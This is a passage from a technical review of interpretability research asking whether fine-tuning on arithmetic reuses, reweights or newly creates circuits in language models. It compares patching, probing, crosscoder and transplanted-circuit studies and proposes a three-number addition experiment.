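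The results on Countdown, the only arithmetic task here, are evidence against Wang and colleagues' explanation. Dream solved about 86% of the problems that Qwen had already solved, but on problems both solved, their circuits shared only 16 of 1,000 edges. Circuits can evidently reorganise even for problems the original model could already solve. However, diffusion training changed how the model processes and generates text as well as the data it was trained on, so the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

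One of their experiments tests whether the shared edges matter, which can't be determined by counting them. Removing the edges that Qwen and Dream share on indirect object identification reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4%. Accuracy therefore depended mostly on about a third of the listed edges, so a low overlap need not mean that little of the original circuit survived. The control is not quite fair, because edges near the top of one list are more likely to appear in the other, so the shared edges probably had higher scores. Random unshared edges with similar scores would be a better comparison.

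The same ablation on the tuned Pythia-1.4B would be better evidence about reuse than its change rates are. If accuracy fell sharply without the edges that were already in the untuned circuit, but stayed high without equally high-scoring new ones, the tuned model would still be relying mainly on old connections. For the two-step task, though, it would be hard to find enough questions that both models answer correctly. The untuned model's accuracy is 0.9%, so finding 500 questions it gets right would take more than 55,000 attempts.

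### Predicting the tuned mechanism from the untuned model

Wang and colleagues' method for choosing layers is awkward because it requires fine-tuning the model first to find out which layers should get more training. Chen, Zhu and Wang, in *Beyond Static Interpretability* (August 2026), try to predict the important parts before the main training begins. They argue that inspecting the untuned model is misleading when the task is new to it, because the neurons it appears to use differ drastically from those the tuned model will use.

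Their method starts with a very small amount of fine-tuning, a single pass over 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. The change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, shows the direction in which training begins to move the model. They then extrapolate along that direction to estimate the score that a neuron $a$ will have after full training:

$$\Delta E^{\text{tuned}}(a) \approx \Delta E^{\theta}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta$$

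$\Delta E^{\theta}(a)$ is the neuron's current score, computed with a neuron-level version of attribution patching. $S$ is the rate at which this score changes as the weights move, and $K$ is how many times farther full training will move the weights than the small step did. The formula averages the rate at the start with the rate at the estimated end, and multiplies by the distance. The right distance isn't known in advance, so Chen and colleagues average the results for ten values of $K$.

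A neuron with a score of 0.1 and a predicted gain of 4 would therefore rank above one that stays at 3, even though someone inspecting the untuned model would miss it. Chen and colleagues report that training only the parameters selected this way works better than training those selected by existing methods. They also report that the method's advantage over a simpler one, which scores the neurons right after the small step, grows as the task gets harder. They tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B, and their experiments included arithmetic tasks of varying complexity.

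A successful prediction would not by itself show that the tuned mechanism was already present, because the pretrained weights and the training data may determine where a new mechanism forms, just as they determine which existing one gets stronger. Examining the two parts of the formula separately could be more useful. If the neurons that matter after tuning had high scores from the start, that would suggest reweighting. If nearly all of their final score came from the predicted gain, they would have been inactive on this task before tuning, which is consistent with rewiring or new formation.

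The extrapolation also assumes that the rate of change moves fairly steadily in one direction during training. That would hold for a component that strengthens gradually, but not for one that does nothing for most of training and then suddenly starts to work. A small initial step would give little warning of that later change.

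## Comparing the internal states of the two models directly

A list of important edges doesn't show what those edges carry. A tuned model starts from the untuned model's weights and keeps its layout, so layer 20 in one corresponds to layer 20 in the other. Researchers can therefore compare activations at the same place in both models on the same prompt, or copy an activation from one model into the other.

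### Copying a skill from the tuned model

Cross-model activation patching runs both models on the same prompt, copies one component's output from one model into the other, and lets the receiving model complete its computation. If copying an output from the fine-tuned model lets the untuned model solve a problem it previously failed, that output contained something the untuned model lacked but its later layers could use.

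Prakash and colleagues introduced the technique in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They compared Llama-7B with three tuned versions: Vicuna, Goat, and FLoat, which they trained on Goat's arithmetic data without LoRA. Although Goat and FLoat were tuned on arithmetic, the study tested entity tracking. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and asks what one of them contains. Untuned Llama already answered 66% of these questions correctly, compared with 14% for guessing among the boxes. The study therefore shows how arithmetic training improved a different skill that the model already had, not how a model learns arithmetic it couldn't do before.

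Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama. Some heads detect the position of the correct object in the list. "Position Transmitter" heads bring that position to the last token, where "Value Fetcher" heads use it to look up the object and copy it. They then ran these heads in the tuned models, replacing each remaining head's output with an average.

| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama's circuit | Faithfulness |
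|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The old circuit restores at least 88% of each tuned model's accuracy, but it would restore 80% of Goat's even if training had left the circuit unchanged and made the whole improvement elsewhere. In that case, the circuit would score 0.66 in Goat. It scores 0.73, so the old heads account for about 7 of the 16 points that Goat gained, and the other 9 depend on heads outside the circuit. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat again, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

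The additional heads did the same jobs as the old ones. The study patched groups of heads between prompts that differed in one respect, such as the position of the correct object, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. Each group kept its function after fine-tuning, and the Value Fetchers became better at theirs. This supports reuse at the level of the algorithm. The additional heads may have done the same job too weakly to count before fine-tuning, or they may have learned it from scratch.

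Cross-model patching then located the improvement. Copying the outputs of Goat's Value Fetcher heads into Llama raised Llama to Goat's full accuracy, and copying those of the Position Transmitter heads gave a smaller but substantial gain. The smaller gain is better evidence that fine-tuning reused an existing circuit. A Value Fetcher's output is more or less the answer itself, such as the word "apple". A Position Transmitter's output only indicates the object's position, so Llama's own Value Fetchers still have to retrieve the object. They did so more often after the patch, which means that part of the mechanism was already in place and had been getting poor input.

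The study left every MLP layer in the circuit without testing any of them. That is reasonable for a task that mostly moves information between tokens, but in arithmetic the late MLPs seem to do much of the computation.

### What copying would show for 12 + 7 + 5

Nobody seems to have published this experiment on sums of three numbers, but we can work out what to expect. Suppose the tuned model solves 12 + 7 + 5 in three stages: an early component computes 19, an attention head moves the 19 to the last token, and a late MLP adds 5. Under reweighting, all three stages existed before training but were weak. Under rewiring, only the head has changed, and before training it did not move the 19 to the last token. Under new formation, suppose that the late MLP's addition is new and the other two stages already existed.

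| Output copied | Direction | Reweighting | Rewiring | New late adder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early sum | Tuned to untuned | Some gain | No gain | No gain |
| Head carrying 19 | Tuned to untuned | Larger gain | Full gain | No gain |
| Late adder | Tuned to untuned | Full gain | Full gain | Full gain |
| Early sum | Untuned to tuned | Some loss | No loss | No loss |
| Head carrying 19 | Untuned to tuned | Larger loss | Full loss | No loss |
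| Late adder | Untuned to tuned | Large loss | Full loss | Full loss |

Copying the late adder's output into the untuned model is the least informative test, although it is the most obvious one, because that output already contains 24 and the untuned model only has to read it out. Copying the head's output is much more useful because it gives the untuned model 19, and the model can get to 24 only if it can add the 5 itself.

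Replacing the tuned model's early output with the untuned model's would test whether fine-tuning created the step that computes the early sum, 19. Prakash and colleagues did not run this test. If the tuned model still answers 24 after the replacement, the untuned model was already computing 19 but not using it. If fine-tuning created the step, the tuned model loses the 19 and answers incorrectly.

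Running the two models on different prompts would show more clearly what the copied output contains. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* counts a patch as successful only if the model outputs exactly the sum from the prompt that supplied the activation. One could extend this rule to partial sums. Suppose the tuned model runs on 12 + 7 + 5 and the untuned model on 30 + 8 + 2. If the copied output holds the finished answer, the untuned model should output 24. If it holds the partial sum 12 + 7 = 19 and the untuned model can add to it, the answer should be 19 + 2 = 21. Repeated answers of the second kind would be hard to explain unless the untuned model contained an adder.

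### Why a failed copy is hard to interpret

The untuned model may have the right adder and still be unable to decode the tuned model's internal states. In the circular digit code that Levy and Geva found, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. If fine-tuning rotated the circle for the units digit by 36 degrees, and the tuned model's later layers adapted to the change, the tuned model would still add correctly. But suppose its partial sum of 19 were passed to the untuned adder with 5 left to add. The untuned adder would decode the 9 as a 0, add 5 to 10, and output 15 instead of 24. The experiment could not distinguish this case from one in which the untuned model had no adder.

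It would help to copy activations on two-number sums first, because both models can do some of those. If the receiving model can use a copied 19 there, a failure at the same place on three-number sums is less likely to come from a difference in encoding. The encoding could still be the cause, since the tuned model might represent a partial sum differently from a final one. In their experiment, Prakash and colleagues found the two models' encodings compatible enough for Llama to use Goat's activations directly. They considered this interesting because the models could have diverged.

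A successful copy has a weakness too. The component that carries an improvement need not be the one that training changed, because it may only be passing on a better signal from earlier layers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, therefore copy weights instead of activations. They put one component's tuned weights into the base model, run it on the same input, and measure how much of the difference between the models this recovers. With $F$ as the measure,

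$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with tuned weights in } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

Sun and colleagues studied instruction following, so their $F$ is the similarity between an internal state and a direction associated with following the instruction. For arithmetic, $F$ could be accuracy. Fine-tuning raised Pythia 2.8B's accuracy from 0.9% to 39.7%, so a swap that brought the untuned model to 20.3% would recover half the gain. The denominator is the whole gain, which avoids dividing by probabilities close to zero.

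Their results suggest that the distinction matters in practice. The weight changes that helped most to produce the instruction-following state were in shallow components, while attention heads in the middle layers collected and routed the signal. A study using only activation patching could have concluded that the change was in the middle layers. For the same reason, some of the improvement in Goat's Value Fetchers may come from the Position Transmitters before them.

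Swapping in the opposite direction would test the late adder directly. If the tuned Pythia could still answer three-number questions with the pretrained weights restored in all its late MLPs, fine-tuning would not have needed to change those MLPs. A failure would again be ambiguous, because the restored layers might contain a working adder that works only on input in the old form.

### Probes at successive stages of training

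Probes avoid the compatibility problem because a researcher can train a separate one for each model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton did this for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its developers published the model after each of three later training stages, which were supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The task was to add two numbers of two, four or six digits, with the working written out column by column.

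Dalton trained 7,744 probes to predict each column's incoming carry, outgoing carry and result digit. The probes covered all 32 layers and several positions in the text, in both the model after supervised fine-tuning and the final model. The table gives accuracy averaged over layers, next to the score for always guessing the most common value.

| Carry | Where the probe reads | Guessing | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
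|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming | End of the prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Incoming | Two-thirds through the working | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Incoming | At the answer | 57.0% | 66.9% | 63.0% |
| Outgoing | End of the prompt | 54.8% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| Outgoing | Two-thirds through the working | 54.8% | 58.0% | 57.1% |
| Outgoing | At the answer | 54.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% |

Probe accuracy never differs by more than four percentage points between the two models. Probes can read carries moderately well at the end of the prompt, before either model has written any working, but hardly at all two-thirds of the way through the prompt. Probes for the digit of the result do no better than guessing.

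Two large digits usually produce a carry, so a probe could predict carries better than chance from a rough trace of the operands, even if the model doesn't use the carry. To test whether each model uses it, Dalton shifted activations along the direction the probe had found, trying to make the model behave as though a carry had appeared or disappeared. This moved the models towards the altered answer no more than shifts in random directions did. A more flexible method learned which part of the activation to swap between two sums. Although it swapped about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, it produced the intended answer on only 1.6% of test pairs in the earlier model and 12.5% in the final one.

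Low probe accuracy is weak evidence too. Each probe had 4,096 inputs but at most 192 training problems, so it could easily have fit chance patterns in the training set. The carry might be clearer in the activations than the probe accuracy suggests.

Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the two models store the carry in the same way, since each probe could find a different direction. The study's cross-model patching tests this more directly. In the 15 natural pairs of problems, patching in layer 27 states from a sum with the opposite carry shifted the log odds towards the other digit by 0.29 and 0.27 within a single model, and by 0.38 and 0.21 across models. A shift of 0.29 multiplies the odds by about 1.3. If the models had used different codes, the cross-model effects should have been clearly smaller. But on 64 controlled problems the effect vanished even within a single model, so the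 patching may never have transferred a carry.

The models did differ in the text they wrote. The earlier model got 96 of 100 sums right and the final model got 95 when they continued from the final model's working, compared with 89 and 91 when they continued from the earlier model's. This result is modest, because both models did better with no working, getting 99 and 98.

Dalton did not probe the pretrained model, which is the larger gap for deciding whether fine-tuning creates a circuit or reuses one. Olmo had already been trained on a lot of mathematics by the end of supervised fine-tuning, so stable carry probes after that point can't show what the model had learned in pretraining. The equivalent test for Pythia would be to probe for the partial sum 19 in 12 + 7 + 5 before and after tuning, and to try each probe on the other model. If a probe trained on the tuned model could find 19 in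 the untuned one, both models would represent the partial sum in a similar form.

### Features that only the tuned model seems to have

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Crosscoders, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced in a preliminary research note, instead search for differences without a list of candidates. A crosscoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild both models' activations from one shared dictionary of features. On any input only a few features are active, and ideally each stands for something recognisable, such as "the running total is in the teens". If $f_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, then

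$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad h^{\text{tuned}} \approx \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}}$$

leaving out constant terms. The activity is the same for both models, but each model has its own vector $d_j$ for the feature. When the two vectors are about equally long, both models have the feature. When the base model's vector has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to be exclusive to the tuned model, and it is tempting to conclude that tuning created it.

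Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of these features are artefacts of how the crosscoder is trained. To keep the number of active features low, the original training objective penalises the length of both vectors. Suppose a feature for the partial sum 19 has strength 1 in the untuned model and 3 in the tuned one. If the penalty is twice the length, then for an input on which $f = 1$ the crosscoder has to minimise

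$$(1 - d^{\text{base}})^2 + (3 - d^{\text{tuned}})^2 + 2\,(d^{\text{base}} + d^{\text{tuned}})$$

The minimum is at $d^{\text{base}} = 0$ and $d^{\text{tuned}} = 2$. The feature now seems to exist only in the tuned model, as if fine-tuning had created it, although fine-tuning only reweighted an existing feature by tripling its strength.

The other artefact arises because the penalty is the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or two separate ones. It may represent "19" with one feature in the tuned model and with a different feature, or a combination of them, in the base model. The first feature will then look exclusive to the tuned model even though both models represent "19". Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

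To check whether a feature is missing from the base model, they find the multiple of its tuned vector that best fits each model's activations, then divide the base model's multiple by the tuned model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The example above gives one third, so it was a mistake to treat that feature as missing from the base model. They applied refined versions of this ratio to Gemma 2 2B and its chat-tuned version, where the original method had found 3,176 features exclusive to the chat model, and most of those features failed the check. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, with no penalty on vector length, mostly avoided both artefacts.

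They also used a form of cross-model patching to test whether the remaining features matter. They added the chat model's features to the base model's activations in the middle layer, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and compared the output with the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the more exclusive half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap, and the less exclusive half closed only 6%. Over whole replies, though, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild mattered at least as much as the part it rebuilt.

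Even a corrected crosscoder can't settle whether fine-tuning on arithmetic creates a new circuit or reuses an old one. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. Suppose untuned Pythia has a feature for 19 but activates it only when 19 is the final answer, while the tuned model also activates it for partial sums. A crosscoder gives each feature a single activity value for both models, so it can't show the feature as on in the tuned model and off in the untuned one. It may instead add a separate, tuned-only feature for partial sums. Rewiring would then look like new formation, for a reason unrelated to the penalty.

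Standard crosscoders also do worst on narrow fine-tuning, such as training on arithmetic. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that standard crosscoders consistently miss the features that matter after such training. A crosscoder's training objective mostly rewards capturing features that are common in ordinary text, and gives little weight to a small change that appears only after "12 + 7 + 5 =". Delta-Crosscoder adds a term for reconstructing the difference between the two models, and it recovered features that controlled the trained behaviour in ten fine-tuned models, none of them trained on arithmetic. The researchers also added the recovered directions to the base model to test whether it already had the capability but did not normally express it. The same test would work well for partial sums.

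*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead reserves some features for each model from the start. This may make real differences easier to find, but reserved features are exclusive by design, so their existence isn't evidence that fine-tuning created anything. Exclusive features can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to activate often and respond to several unrelated things.

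*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) seems to be the crosscoder study that comes closest to mathematics. It compares a base model with one tuned for reasoning and looks for features that make the model more or less likely to write "wait" and reconsider. One of the features it describes is active on the final answer in the working of a math problem, but we can learn little from this about how the model got the numbers.

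The difference between two models may not break down into separate features. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, and propose constructing the difference from parts they understand, then measuring how much of the tuned model's performance this recovers. For three-number sums, one might add a direction that makes untuned Pythia carry the partial sum forward. A large recovery would be good evidence for reuse, since the weights doing the addition would all come from pretraining, but a small one might only mean that the researcher had chosen the wrong parts.

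### Splitting each layer's output in two

The subtraction in *TuCo* gives each layer $l$ a part from pretraining (PTC) and a part from tuning (FTC). Both versions of the layer receive the tuned model's residual stream $x_l$:

$$\text{PTC}_l = f_l^{\text{pretrained}}(x_l) \qquad\qquad \text{FTC}_l = f_l^{\text{tuned}}(x_l) - f_l^{\text{pretrained}}(x_l)$$

The two parts add up exactly to the tuned layer's output. Each part is then summed over all layers at the last token. The prompt's score is the size of the tuning total divided by the sum of the sizes of both totals.

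Any tuned model can be split this way, because the split only subtracts one output and adds it back. A model tuned on poetry would also have a tuning part on "12 + 7 + 5 =" if tuning had changed how it processes that prompt. The score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of change. Suppose a layer writes the vector (3, 0) before training. If training doubles it to (6, 0), the tuning part is (3, 0). If training instead adds something unrelated and the layer writes (3, 3), the tuning part is (0, 3). Both cases score 0.5, although the first is reweighting and the second may be a new function.

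The tuning part affects behaviour. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, who developed the method, multiplied this part by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 throughout the network. In most of their models, a larger factor gradually increased agreement with statements of Christian belief. Choosing the best factor for each task also improved scores on a broad multiple-choice exam by 1 to 3% on average. A factor of 0 would give the untuned model and 1 the tuned one, so scaling the tuning part could show whether skill at three-number sums appears gradually or suddenly as the factor rises. Either result would fit more than one explanation, though, because even a gradual increase in a signal the pretrained model already had can change the most likely answer abruptly.

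The layer-by-layer values could be more useful than the overall score, because both versions of a layer receive the tuned model's input. Suppose layer 20's MLP has the same weights as before, but now receives 19 and 5 and writes 24 for the first time. Its whole output is then attributed to pretraining, which is correct if the MLP could already add and tuning only gave it new inputs. *TuCo* treats attention and the MLP as one unit, so the split would have to be calculated for the MLP alone. If the pretrained part of the late MLPs' output already favoured 24 when the tuned model supplied the input, those layers could do the addition before fine-tuning.

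## Experiments in which the starting circuit is known

Researchers can avoid overlooking a component in the untuned model by using small models whose abilities they chose themselves. They fine-tune such a model on a related task and then check what happened to its original circuit.

### Counting a's, then counting b's

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) took models that could count the a's in a string of letters and fine-tuned them to count the b's. They built some of these models with Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into transformer weights. They trained the others, which had about 3 million parameters each, on strings from an artificial grammar.

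The proportion of fine-tuning strings with exactly one more b than a varied from none to all. A model could get those strings right by counting the a's and adding 1. With 9 a's and 10 b's, this shortcut gives the correct number of b's, 10, but with 4 a's and 10 b's it gives 5. Jain and colleagues call a small change on top of an intact ability a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability, the tuned model computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ here adds 1.

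Models that had hardly ever counted b's in pretraining did learn this wrapper. After tuning, they counted b's well only in strings with exactly one more b than a, so they must have been using the a's. In models tuned with a low learning rate (the size of each weight update), removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the old ability, and accuracy on the new task fell. Linear probes could also still recover the number of a's from the tuned models.

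Jain and colleagues then retrained the tuned models to count a's. Models that had often counted both letters in pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 updates, and those that had rarely counted b's took about 3,000. A comparison model that had started out counting b's took 4,500 updates and succeeded only with the higher of two learning rates.

They found a similar pattern in language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned these models to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one tuned model, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 69% within 300 updates. A model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 44%.

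Quick recovery shows that much of the old ability survived, but not that the new ability uses the old one, because fine-tuning could leave the old counter in place and add another. The failures on strings without the shortcut are better evidence of reuse.

A model could take a similar shortcut in arithmetic if every training question ended in "+ 5". It could answer them all with a two-number adder and a wrapper that adds 5, but it would fail on 12 + 7 + 6. Stolfo and colleagues varied all three numbers, so a fixed adjustment like this can't explain Pythia's improvement.

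The conclusion that fine-tuning rarely changes an ability also depends on the training conditions. When Jain and colleagues used a larger learning rate and data without the shortcut, the Tracr model's attention pattern changed. Even for the grammar models with the least prior training on b's, b's appeared in about one counting example in 1,000, so none of these models was learning a completely new task.

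### From three digits to six

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on three-digit addition and worked out how they add. The first layer adds the digits in each column. An attention head in the second layer passes along whether the column to the right produces a carry, and the last MLP layer adds the 1. Without that MLP, the models still got each digit right at least 90% of the time in sums with no carries. When the first digit needed a carry from the middle column, they got it right only 14% of the time, and adding 1 to that digit by hand corrected the other 86%.

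Kruthoff then trained a version with room for six digits, still using only three-digit sums. Halfway through training, it got about 20% of six-digit sums right, but by the end it got only 2%. After Kruthoff fine-tuned the halfway model on 500 six-digit sums, it got 94% of six-digit sums and 97% of three-digit sums right.

This fine-tuning seems to have reweighted existing structure, most of which was visible beforehand. The attention patterns that pair up the digits of each column already covered all six columns, and tuning made them clearer. The first layer already separated columns that add up to 10 or more from the rest, although the separation was poor in the three columns the model had never been trained on.

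It is less clear whether the carrying step was reused. Removing the last MLP did not clearly disable carrying in this model, either before or after tuning, although an analysis of the tuned MLP's weights found a direction associated with carries. Some of the six-digit carrying could therefore be new.

Kruthoff also takes the weight norm, which changed by only 0.2% (from about 481 to 482), as evidence that the tuned model stayed close to the original. But the norm measures the overall size of the weights, so it can stay the same even when individual weights change a lot. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. The short training run is better evidence, because 50 updates at a learning rate of 0.00014 could move any single weight by only about 0.007.

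Kruthoff also trained a model from the start on three-digit sums with 100 six-digit sums mixed in, and it reached 93% accuracy on six-digit sums. Its last MLP seemed mainly to correct sums that need no carry. The fine-tuned model's attention patterns resembled those of the untuned model more than those of the model trained on mixed sums, as one would expect if fine-tuning had kept an existing circuit. Another test would be to fine-tune the original model from the end of its training run, when some of its six-digit attention patterns had broken down. If fine-tuning relies on those patterns, the model should learn more slowly from that point.

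In these models, unlike ordinary language models, each position can read the whole question in both directions. When Kruthoff mixed 500 six-digit sums into the training of small models that work from left to right, accuracy on six digits reached only 59%. Kruthoff describes the evidence of a similar mechanism in larger models as suggestive. In Llemma 7B, a language model trained for mathematics, removing two heads with the same kind of attention pattern lowered accuracy on four-digit sums from 87% to 30%.

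Extra digits are also easier for a transformer to handle than extra numbers. Every column needs the same operation, and a layer applies the same weights at every position, so it can process six columns in parallel as easily as three. But the model may have to finish the first addition before it can add a third number, so a circuit that extends easily to longer numbers could still be unable to add three of them.

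### An adder inside a larger network

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) controlled the starting circuit more directly. They trained a two-layer model to add, worked out its algorithm, and copied its weights into a larger, untrained network. They then trained the combined network on 80% subtraction and 20% addition.

Their identification of the addition circuit is well supported. In a five-digit model, they kept about a third of the nodes (here, an attention head or MLP at one token position) and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept the same number of randomly chosen nodes.

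In one six-digit example, the network started with an inserted addition circuit of 48 nodes. After training, it used between 60% and 88% of these nodes, depending on the type of question, and 39 of the 48 now helped with more than one type. Nodes that had computed the last digit of the sum of two digits now also subtracted each digit from the other. Given 7 and 4, such a node originally produced 1, the last digit of 11. After training, it also produced 3 (7 − 4) and 7 (4 − 7 after borrowing 10).

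The components are reused, but the subtraction is new, because no part of the addition model could subtract. Comparing the important nodes would not reveal this difference, either here or in Pythia.

The shared nodes are also weak evidence that the network inherited its method of subtraction from the adder. When Quirke and colleagues trained networks on both operations from scratch, individual nodes again contributed to both. Even whole algorithms can recur without inheritance. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* reports that two addition models learned essentially the same algorithm despite different random seeds and optimisation methods. So if a tuned model uses the same algorithm as its pretrained version, the task may be part of the reason.

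Quirke and colleagues also tried to keep the inserted circuit fixed by restoring its original weights every 100 training steps. The six-digit networks they left free to change failed on at most 5 subtraction questions per million. Networks with restored attention heads failed on 8 per million, and those with both heads and MLPs restored failed on 3,120. They conclude that fixing the weights constrains learning too much.

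Even with 3,120 failures per million, the network answered 99.7% of subtraction questions correctly, so it could evidently learn to subtract without lasting changes to the old circuit. The networks with restored weights had more room for new components because they had four layers, while the others had two or three. Whether training modifies an old part or builds a new one may therefore depend on the model's spare capacity.

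### One adder for numbers and variables

The inserted adder had to learn a new operation. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) studied a simpler case, in which the operation stays the same but the model gets the numbers in a different way. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, where the count returns to 0 after 58. Some questions gave the numbers directly, as in "17 + 32", and others required the model to look up a variable's value, as in "b = 17, b + 32".

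In both cases the second attention layer brings the two numbers to the last token, where the network's only MLP adds them. The vectors entering that MLP were almost the same whether the numbers were given directly or through variables. Exoo and colleagues isolated this last part of the network and tested it on all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, and it got all but two right (99.94%).

The adder could therefore handle input from either route. If an adder in a language model could also take a partial sum as input, the model could use it both for 12 + 7 and for the last step of 12 + 7 + 5, which is 19 + 5, provided that the 19 reached it early enough and in the right form.

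However, the model learned both skills in a single training run, with no separate fine-tuning stage. It learned to add plain numbers first, reaching nearly perfect test accuracy while it was still learning to use variables, so the order resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning. But the training data contained questions with variables from the start, which could have influenced the adder as it formed. The plain questions also continued throughout, so training continued to favor keeping the adder intact.

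A fine-tuning version would train the model only on plain numbers, freeze the MLP, and then introduce variables. If the model learned them equally well, it would have connected an existing adder to a new source of input, which is rewiring. Exoo and colleagues' results suggest that the model would need a fair number of training examples that combine variables with addition. Their model generalised to sums of two variables only when the training data contained at least about one such question for every five with plain numbers.

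### A circuit that is certainly new

*A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) provides the opposite case, in which pretrained models have an arithmetic circuit that they definitely did not have before. Sah derived the circuit's weights mathematically and wrote them into two models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. The circuit calculates sums, differences and products of numbers with up to six digits.

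Sah widened Granite's residual stream from 2,560 dimensions to 3,700, which gives the circuit its own space for the calculation. Layers 0 to 10 find the numbers and the operation, layers 11 to 29 calculate, and layers 30 to 39 turn the result into tokens. Only 1.33 million of the added weights are non-zero, about 0.036% of the model's size.

| Version | Accuracy, Granite 4.2 3B | Accuracy, Qwen 3.5 4B |
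|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| With the compiled circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Same extra width, circuit switched off | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Original model tuned with LoRA on 12,800 examples | 42.2% | 61.7% |

The third row shows that the gain comes from the circuit, not the extra width. The LoRA results are weak evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve, because Sah trained for only 400 steps and Qwen's performance got worse.

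We can predict from the way Sah built the circuit what we should find if we use the methods in the earlier sections to compare Granite before and after this change. These predictions are not experimental results.

| Method | Expected result | Would it identify the circuit as new? |
|---|---|---|
| Patching whole MLP layers | MLPs in the second half of the network probably matter more | No |
| Comparing circuits made of heads and MLP layers | Some added heads, many familiar MLP layers, many changed edges | Only in part |
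| Ranking individual neurons | The most important neurons are nearly all among the added ones | Yes |
| Probing for carries | Easy to read in the added dimensions, no easier than before in the original ones | Yes, if one probes the two parts separately |
| Copying intermediate results into the original model | No gain, because the original model has no matching dimensions | Not by itself |
| Crosscoder with Minder and colleagues' check | Carry features with a ratio near 0 | Yes, if it learns these rare features |
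| Splitting each layer's output as in *TuCo* | The circuit's output counts entirely as tuning | No, because strengthening an old circuit also produces a tuning part |
| Removing a small part of the tuned model | Accuracy returns to its original level | No, because a wrapper behaves in the same way |

The first row is the most relevant to Pythia. Sah's circuit shares no arithmetic with the original model, yet it would probably make Granite's late MLPs more important, as fine-tuning did in Pythia. The layer-level result in Pythia is therefore compatible with fine-tuning having created a completely new circuit.

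The last row shows that pruning alone does not distinguish a wrapper, which needs the old ability, from a circuit like Sah's, which bypasses it. Removing a few neurons restored the old ability in Jain and colleagues' models, and switching off Sah's circuit restores Granite's old accuracy. Switching off the original arithmetic neurons while leaving the added part in place would separate the two cases. A wrapper should then fail, but Granite should still get nearly all the answers right. In the tuned Pythia, one could switch off the neurons that the untuned model uses for two-number addition and measure accuracy on three-number questions. A large drop would favour reuse, although it could also occur if fine-tuning had given those neurons a new function.

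Ordinary fine-tuning would not separate a new circuit so neatly, because it has to fit any new computation into the dimensions the model already uses. Sah's attempts to do this by hand show that those dimensions have little spare room. One version, which cleared space for the circuit inside Granite's original 2,560 dimensions, got 97.5% of a larger arithmetic test right, but its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 14.3 to 1,743. A method that easily detects Sah's circuit might therefore miss one that fine-tuning had spread across existing components.

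### The missing three-number experiment

Sah's circuit is designed to ignore longer sums such as 12 + 7 + 5, and none of the other studies here fine-tuned a model with a known two-number adder to add three numbers. Quirke and colleagues' addition models would be a good starting point. One copy could be fine-tuned as it is and another with extra untrained layers on top. The first copy would have to fit the second addition into its existing layers, while the other would have room for another adder later in the network. Switching off the original adder after fine-tuning would show whether either copy still depended on it.

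Even a clear result might not apply to Pythia 2.8B. Quirke and colleagues' models add digit by digit, using one algorithm that is almost perfectly accurate, whereas larger language models seem to combine many imprecise heuristics. Fine-tuning could strengthen some of these heuristics, give others new inputs, and add a few that pretraining never produced. A small model with only one algorithm for addition has much less room for such a mixture of changes.

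## Training from pretrained weights compared with training from scratch

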